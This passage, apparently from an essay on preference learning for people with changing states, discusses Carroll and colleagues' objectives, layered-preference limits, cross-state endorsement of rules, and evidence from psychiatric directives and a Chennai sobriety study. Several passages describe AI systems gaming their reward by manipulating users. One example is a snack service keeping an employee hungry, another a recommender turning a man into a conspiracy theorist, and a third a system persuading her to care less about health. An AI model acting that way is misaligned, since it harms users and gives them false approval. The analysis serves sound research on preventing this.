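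If hunger works like Bill's terror, the employee's hungry scores don't express the values of a separate self, and a designer could leave them out. Testing for inner conflict at least doesn't depend on which snack she picks, but it isn't very reliable. Someone with a strong enough craving may have no attention left for feeling torn, and a woman who has always heard that mothers should endure labour may feel torn about asking for pain relief that she has good reason to want.

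### Systems that can change the state

The number of hungry occasions has been fixed so far, but a snack service that chose its own delivery times could change it, and the frequency rule would then reward the service for keeping the employee hungry. Suppose the service stocks only crisps and its reward is her average score. It gets 4.8 on the ordinary schedule, but 8.3 if it delivers later, so that she is hungry on nine occasions out of ten. Stocking both snacks doesn't remove the incentive, because her average would still rise from 6.6 to 8.6.

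This assumes that hunger itself isn't unpleasant. Suppose it takes 8 units off the utility of every hungry occasion. Her choices between snacks would be the same, and so would the ranking of crisps and fruit on a fixed schedule. But crisps would now be worth only 1 to her when hungry and 2 when satiated, so the service would do better by keeping her fed. Pettigrew shows that this is a general problem. The utilities of different selves need only share a unit when a decision doesn't affect which selves exist, but they must also share a zero point when it does. Comparisons between snacks can't establish that zero point.

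Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of systems that can change the people they serve. In the model, a person's cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs, emotions and visceral factors. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change both the world and θ. The researchers doubt that a change in hunger should count as a change in what someone wants rewarded, but they include such changes because current reward-learning methods can't separate them from changes in preferences.

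One of their examples is a software trainer for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. The trainer can leave her alone, in which case she stays tired, or nudge her to work out, which makes her energised. At each step, tired Diana gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system, which would treat a tired Diana as follows:

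| Objective | How it scores each step | What the trainer does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the state she is in at that step | Nudges, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | By the state she ends up in | Nudges |
| Initial reward | By the state she started in | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the states she would have been in without the system | Leaves her alone |
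| Constrained real-time reward | By her current state, but the system may not alter how her states develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | By her current state, looking only one step ahead | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | By one state that the designer picks | Depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | By every state she could be in, and none may do worse than without the system | Leaves her alone |

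Real-time reward corresponds to the frequency rule. Over three steps, nudging her gives a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving her alone gives 30. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple world with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will bring about the switch. The theorem doesn't apply directly to hunger and fatigue, which come and go, but the snack service has the same kind of incentive.

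The fact that Diana will be glad afterwards is not enough reason for the trainer to nudge her. Exactly the same numbers describe another example, in which a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad to see more conspiracy videos. A rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so a designer who wants the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone needs some further reason to trust energised Diana more than converted Bob.

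Later approval is weak evidence for the same reason. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging a government's nudges by whether the people nudged would approve. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values.

A state-conditional reward gives the designer Diana's scores when tired and when energised, but the designer still has to choose which scores to use. Carroll and colleagues note that always using the current state's score is the real-time objective, even though it might look like the neutral way to read such a model.

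One way to remove the service's incentive to delay lunch is to fix the weights at the frequencies that would occur without the service, as the natural shifts objective does. Every delivery would then be scored with 40% of the weight on her hungry judgments and 60% on her satiated ones, whatever the service did to her schedule. But this also removes the reward for changing states for the better. If a system at a pain clinic halved the time patients spent in pain, the objective would still weight their judgments as though they were in pain as often as before.

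Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the ParetoUD objective, is a unanimity rule. It accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every reachable cognitive state. From the accepted policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another. This is the best protection on the list against a system that harms one state to benefit another. In the snack example, though, the result depends on what is already on the shelf. The rule allows either snack on an empty shelf but forbids replacing fruit with crisps, because the satiated state would lose 3 units each time. Diana's trainer may do nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if it permits no action, designers might ask whether to build the system.

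*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) also raises a philosophical objection to giving every possible state a veto. Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. By that standard, if Diana takes up exercise, how she would have felt about that life had she stayed on the couch doesn't count. But if only the selves that come to exist count, a system can again do well by choosing which selves come to exist.

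### Limiting conflict between layers of preference

A recent proposal avoids adding up what different parts of a person want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A hungry employee may want crisps and value her health at the same moment. Kanwal and Tran would have a system maximise its best estimate of her well-being, but only within limits, one of which is on how much her layers conflict. They measure the disagreement D at each moment and require that

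Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where θₜ is her preferences at time t, sₜ is her situation, γ can reduce the weight of distant conflict, and ε is the most conflict the system may allow.

One suggested measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two layers give the same choice probabilities and 1 bit when they would never lead to the same choice. Suppose the employee would pick crisps 30% of the time if she followed her health values. If she followed her short-term wants, she would pick them 90% of the time when hungry and 40% when satiated. The disagreement is about 0.30 bits on each hungry occasion and 0.01 on each satiated one. With four hungry occasions out of the ten and γ equal to 1, the total is 1.23 bits. A limit of 1.5 bits would allow four hungry occasions but not five, so it would stop the snack service from delaying her lunch.

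The limit is less useful for deciding which snack to stock. It measures conflict within her preferences, so the choice of snack matters only if it changes those preferences or her situation. A system could also meet the limit in an unwelcome way, by persuading her to care less about health. If her values came to favour crisps 80% of the time, total conflict would fall to about 0.8 bits.

A separate limit on influence is meant to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under some baseline, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one time. Ordinary hunger before lunch wouldn't count against the system, because it would occur anyway. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where not changing someone's preferences may leave that person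 worse off.

They also require that the person, looking back from the end of the period, doesn't reject what happened. That seems sensible for slow changes in values, but for visceral states it makes the timing of the review important. If the period ends just before dinner, the employee will be hungry when reviewing the manager's decision to stock fruit. If it ends an hour later, the employee will be full. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer window, which would include both states but again require a way to combine the judgments made in each.

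Their framework is a sketch, and they leave the choice of layers, distance measures and the size of each limit for later work. Those choices could matter as much as the weights in an average. If the limit were 1 bit instead of 1.5, the employee's ordinary schedule would break the rule, and the system would have to feed her earlier, change what she wants or change what she values.

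## Asking each state to accept rules that bind the other

A designer can ask a person which rules they would accept, instead of choosing weights or limits for them. An office worker who wants crisps when hungry and fruit when full might agree, in both states, that the vending machine should make her wait ten minutes for crisps. This approach can work even though she ranks the snacks differently in the two states, unlike Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity relation.

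### The procedure

Cross-state endorsement requires acceptance in both the state that a rule protects and the state that it restricts. For the vending machine, it could work as follows:

1. The designer names a class of decisions, such as the employee's snack purchases on weekday afternoons.
2. The designer states a rule, when it applies and when it ends. For example, the machine will sell her only fruit between three and six o'clock for the next four weeks.
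3. The designer asks her to accept or refuse the rule once after lunch, when she is full, and once late in the afternoon, when she is hungry, using the same words both times.
4. If she accepts both times, the machine applies the rule, even on afternoons when she objects.
5. If she refuses either time, the machine follows a default that the designer announced beforehand, such as selling her whatever she asks for.

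When she accepts a rule in one state and refuses it in another, the outcome depends on the default. If the machine sells anything by default, a single refusal when hungry keeps the crisps available. If it sells only fruit unless she accepts a rule that allows crisps, a single refusal after lunch keeps them out. The procedure therefore still requires weighing her states against each other, but only where her answers differ. In those cases, a sensible default is often the option she can most easily undo, such as holding an angry resignation letter until morning.

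### Schelling and Elster on binding oneself

The procedure grew out of work on self-command. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes smokers and dieters as behaving like two people competing for control. In the smoker's case, one wants clean lungs and the other adores tobacco. The "straight" one is often in charge most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the other's plan.

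In his 1982 lectures, Schelling distinguishes such contests from ordinary changes of mood. Someone with no appetite after breakfast can still plan a sensible dinner because they want their later preferences to prevail, as if a manager looked after all their moods fairly. A smoker trying to quit has no such manager. Each self has strong preferences about what happens while the other is in command, and the two can hardly negotiate because they are never present at the same time.

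Schelling also reports a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster, author of *Ulysses and the Sirens*, for deciding which self is authentic. Elster thought that typically only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which is absorbed in the current episode, and he took this difference as a basis for the decision. For the rarer cases where both selves plan, Schelling suggests that each might hire an attorney, and the attorneys could strike a bargain.

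Cross-state endorsement is more like the bargain than Elster's test. The employee makes rules after lunch because she plans well then, but they still burden her when she is hungry.

### Why one acceptance is not enough

Suppose the employee considers the fruit-only rule after lunch. She correctly judges that better health would bring her a benefit of 8 units each afternoon. Going without crisps is a loss of 10 units when she is hungry, but only 2 when she is full. With an α of 0.4 in the projection formula, she predicts a loss of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and accepts. Late in the afternoon, she feels the full loss of 10 and refuses. Her refusal is correct, because the rule would leave her 2 units worse off every afternoon. A designer who asked only after lunch would have adopted the rule with her apparent consent.

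People can also make this mistake in a hot state. Schelling worried that if the law enforced promises to oneself, the "wrong" self might act first and protect its power to keep liquor in the office. In a milder case, suppose the employee is hungry and considers a discounted plan that delivers a large dinner every evening and doesn't allow cancellations. The discount is worth 8 units. She loses 10 units if she has to take a dinner when she is full, but only 2 if she is hungry. She again predicts a loss of 6.8 and accepts, whereas after a meal she would refuse.

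In both examples, she refuses in the state that the rule restricts. Suppose people in each state undervalue what matters in the other. Someone in the restricted state then feels the rule's full burden and underestimates its benefit, so if they still accept it, the benefit must be at least as large as the burden. They would also accept it in the protected state, where the benefit looks larger and the burden smaller. Under this assumption, a designer who asked only in the restricted state would never adopt a harmful rule.

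The designer would lose some good rules, however. Suppose better health is worth 12 units to the employee when she is full but seems worth only 3 when she is hungry. When hungry, she predicts a benefit of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.4. This is less than the 10 units she would give up, so she refuses a rule that would leave her 2 units better off.

The assumption can also fail. Consider a man with recurring back pain and a rule that he must do his exercises during every flare-up. The burden of the exercises is 10 units when he is in pain and would be 2 when he is comfortable. A stronger back is worth 8 to him when he is comfortable but seems worth 16 when he is in pain. When comfortable, he predicts a burden of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, which is less than 8, so he accepts the rule. When in pain, he predicts a benefit of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 16 = 11.2, which is more than 10, so he accepts it again. He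 agrees to a harmful rule in both states because he underestimates the burden when comfortable and overestimates the benefit when in pain.

### Sobriety payments in Chennai

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, measured how much people wanted limits on their own drinking and how much alcohol was in their blood when they decided. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited a study office in the evening and took a breathalyser test. One group repeatedly chose between sobriety incentives and a fixed payment for the following six study days. The incentives paid a driver 120 rupees if he arrived sober and 60 if he did not. The fixed payment was 90, 120 or 150 rupees, whether or not he was sober.

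About half of the drivers chose the incentives over a fixed 120 rupees, even though this couldn't earn them more and lost them 60 rupees whenever they arrived drunk. About a third chose the incentives over a fixed 150 rupees, giving up at least 30 rupees a day, about a tenth of their earnings. This is unusually strong demand. In an experiment on work tasks that Schilbach cites, 59% of students wanted to restrict their later choices when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents.

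Drivers with more alcohol in their blood were less likely to choose the incentives. The published estimates imply that a man with a blood alcohol level of 0.09%, the average for drivers who received no incentives, was about 10 percentage points less likely than a sober man to choose the incentives over 120 rupees. Drinking may reduce people's desire for limits. Schilbach suggests another explanation, that the incentives worked better for men who managed to arrive sober. Sobriety at the time of choosing wasn't randomly assigned, so the data can't separate these explanations.

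It is also unclear whether the rule restricts drunkenness or craving. The incentives bind a man who wants his first drink at eleven in the morning, and a driver who is drunk in the evening has already had that drink. A closer test would ask the same driver about the incentives once during a craving and once without one. Still, the difference of 10 points is modest compared with the overall demand, so a fair number of the men who had been drinking presumably chose incentives that would pay them less for drinking. People in a hot state may not always reject limits.

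The incentives raised the share of drivers who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third, but the drivers mostly shifted their drinking to later in the day and hardly drank less overall. The rule worked for a driver who wanted a clear head during the day, but would have disappointed one who accepted it as a way to drink less. Anyone proposing a rule should therefore say what it is likely to change.

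### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatrists already use self-binding directives, which resemble one half of the procedure. In these documents, a person consents in advance to treatment they expect to refuse during a later episode of illness. Much of the research concerns bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania or depression between periods of health. Mania can change a person's beliefs as well as their desires, so the findings may not apply to hunger or fatigue.

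Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Respondents said whether a care plan should still apply if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

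The researchers also studied the reasons 565 of the respondents gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One agreed in hindsight that they had lacked the capacity to decide when last detained, but said they had seen it very differently at the time. Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date, and 26 thought a person's thinking during an episode can be valid. Another common objection was that overruling people violates their rights.

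One opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done while manic, and considered their depressions far more destructive. They expected a psychiatrist to press them to accept treatment for both. This is a good reason to ask about each state separately instead of treating "ill" as a single state.

The survey may overstate support. Only about 6% of the mailing list completed it, even counting a parallel version for carers, and the question began with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. However, experience of detention doesn't seem to have reduced support. Among the 193 people who had experienced it and explained their answers, 85% supported self-binding, compared with 80% of the others.

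Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, though few people have one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven people with a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). Many valued the chance to start treatment before the patient became dangerous. One patient explained that staff could not have admitted them without a directive because their condition never reached the legal threshold.

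The interviews also show how a rule can fail after someone has accepted it. One patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", but the patient found it hard to say when this became the beginning of mania. Another said staff had dismissed a warning from the patient's sister, who turned out to be right. A crisis could develop faster than legal authorisation could be obtained. In one case, a patient's directive asked for medication at once, but hospital staff learned of the directive only a week after she arrived. A vending machine avoids most of these problems if it applies a rule by the clock, but not if it has to detect hunger.

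*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with six patients, six relatives and five professionals, and a group discussion with five researchers. German law has no explicit provision for these directives, so participants were mostly judging an idea. Patients and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even against the patient's will, but participants were more critical of early forced medication. Patients also hoped that a directive would protect them from the shame and guilt that can follow a manic episode. Participants worried that a lower threshold for intervention could lead to more coercion, and one professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel.

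Even a directive that works well binds in only one direction. People write it when they are well, and others apply it to them when they are ill, without asking them to accept it during an episode. Similarly, the employee accepted the fruit-only rule in only one state, after lunch, and her prediction was wrong.

### Patients' views during treatment and afterwards

Some evidence about the other half of the procedure comes from psychiatric patients admitted against their will. For *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), staff at 20 Norwegian emergency units asked newly admitted patients whether they wanted to be there. Of 1,232 involuntary patients, 30% said yes. These patients tended to be less aggressive than the rest. Police had brought in 31% of them, compared with 62% of those who did not want admission.

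Taken with the 77% support in the UK survey, this suggests that cross-state endorsement would reject many directives that people accept when well. But the two figures come from different people answering different questions. Someone may hate being in hospital tonight and still agree that the doctors should have brought them in, or accept a rule about future admissions.

More patients approve of their admission later, but far from all do. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports on interviews with 1,353 involuntary patients in ten European countries three months after admission. Of these patients, 63% approved of their admission, including 58% of those who had received medication by force and 65% of the others. Hustoft and colleagues cite an English study in which 40% considered their admission justified a year later, and *Coercion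 in psychiatric care* cites a review with estimates ranging from 33% to 81%.

In the Danish study *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia as they left hospital. None thought their stay had been entirely necessary. They described themselves as having been angry, stressed or even well, but not psychotic. The sample is too small to show how common this view is, but a designer can't assume that, once an episode ends, everyone will come to approve of having been hospitalized.

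Later approval doesn't prove that the treatment was right, either. Schelling first thought Captain Ahab's case easy because, in Ahab's place, he would have thanked the men who held him down. He then imagines thanking them, learning that his other leg is infected and needs burning too, and wondering whether to take back his thanks for fear that people would treat them as permission to do it again. Asking whether he would accept the treatment a second time is a better test than asking whether he is grateful, because saying yes could lead to his being burned again.

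### Impaired judgment and the veto

A person deep in mania may not be able to understand a rule, in which case their accepting or refusing it means little. The model in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* allows others to enforce a directive only after an assessment finds that the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Most of the UK respondents seemed to assume this condition. By contrast, *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that others would usually enforce while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Enforcement is much harder to justify in that case.

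Ordinary hunger and tiredness don't remove this capacity, so a designer has no general reason to ignore a hungry person's refusal. The designer might test for capacity by asking the person to explain the rule and its consequences in their own words. If they can't, the designer would need a one-way directive with other safeguards. Participants in the German study suggested that both the treating psychiatrist and an independent one should assess capacity.

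Even with full capacity, someone with a strong craving may refuse every limit, and the procedure then doesn't protect them. A milder rule may help. Suppose a ten-minute wait for crisps gives the employee a benefit of 5 units and imposes a burden of 4 when she is hungry and 1 when she is full. She would accept it in both states. The wait gives her less than the 8 units of the fruit-only rule, but it still makes her better off overall. Schelling notes that the law uses delay similarly, for example by issuing marriage licences only in the daytime. A delay prevents an impulsive act if the impulse passes before the delay ends.

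If she refuses every version when hungry, the designer should consider that she may be right. The opponents of self-binding who defended their thinking during an episode made this point. A procedure that always bypassed her refusal would be one-way binding.

### When and how to ask

Because of the immediacy effect, the employee may refuse a rule that starts now but accept the same rule if it starts next week. A designer who wants acceptance could therefore ask well before the rule starts. The designer can't tell from the employee's choices which answer to trust, so it would be safer to ask about both starting dates and treat different answers as disagreement.

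A single answer may also reflect a passing mood or a misread question. Schelling mentions that if people kept making hasty contracts, the law could require them to ratify each one three times, at set intervals. Requiring three acceptances in each state would screen out most careless answers, since someone who answered by tossing a coin would accept all six times less than 2% of the time. But someone who wants the rule and accepts it on 90% of occasions would lose it almost half the time. Requiring two acceptances out of three in each state would keep the rule for 94% of such people, but it would also let through a quarter of the coin-tossers' rules.

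Asking people repeatedly does not protect them from pressure that is present in every state. The objection Schelling found most convincing was that others could coerce people into "voluntary" restraint. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. An employer might similarly give canteen discounts only to staff who accept the fruit-only rule. The vending company could also propose only rules that favour its more profitable snacks. Employees should therefore be able to propose rules themselves and refuse any rule without losing anything else.

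### Rules that expire and reviews in both states

A person may have good reasons to abandon a rule they once accepted. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Schelling asks how to design a way out of a commitment that is meant to have no way out. An expiry date is a partial answer, since it limits the harm from a bad rule without letting the person escape the rule during a craving.

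The drivers in Chennai worked under a rule like this, because each choice lasted only six study days. The share who chose the incentives rose slightly over time, if it changed at all. At the end, drivers who had spent fifteen study days on the incentives were about 14 percentage points more likely to choose them over a fixed 120 or 150 rupees than drivers who had never received them. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8 points, but it suggests that experiencing a limit can make people more willing to accept it. Schilbach can't rule out that some drivers chose the incentives to please the researchers, though he thinks the sums at stake make this less likely.

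How long a rule should last depends on how often the states recur. Four weeks include many hungry afternoons, but someone with bipolar disorder may go a year without an episode, so a one-year directive could expire before they had learned anything from it. It might be better for a directive to last until a set time after the next episode. In van Melle and colleagues' study, one Dutch patient said they had learned more from each episode, so they could name the medicines they liked and disliked. Other participants worried that people don't review their directives often enough.

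A review should take place in both states, as the original questions did. Even then, the man with back pain might renew his harmful rule. When comfortable, he may have forgotten how much the exercises hurt, and when in pain, he may still overrate a stronger back. The designer can do better by asking him how bad the exercises are while he is doing them and how much his stronger back is worth when he is comfortable. If he can report both on the same scale, comparing the 10 with the 8 will show that the rule isn't worth keeping. Otherwise, the designer still has to find a way to compare units between states.

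None of the studies described here used a preference learner. Nor did any ask the same people about the same rule in both states, adopt it only if they accepted both times, and follow the results. An office canteen could run such a test with little risk. It could randomly assign some employees to decide on the fruit-only rule after lunch, and others to decide both after lunch and late in the afternoon. After four weeks, it could ask everyone, in both states, whether they wanted to renew the rule. If fewer people in the second group adopted the rule but a larger share of them kept it, the second question would have prevented some mistakes. To find out how often that question had also blocked a good rule, the canteen would need to try the rule for a week with some of the people who had refused it, if they agreed.
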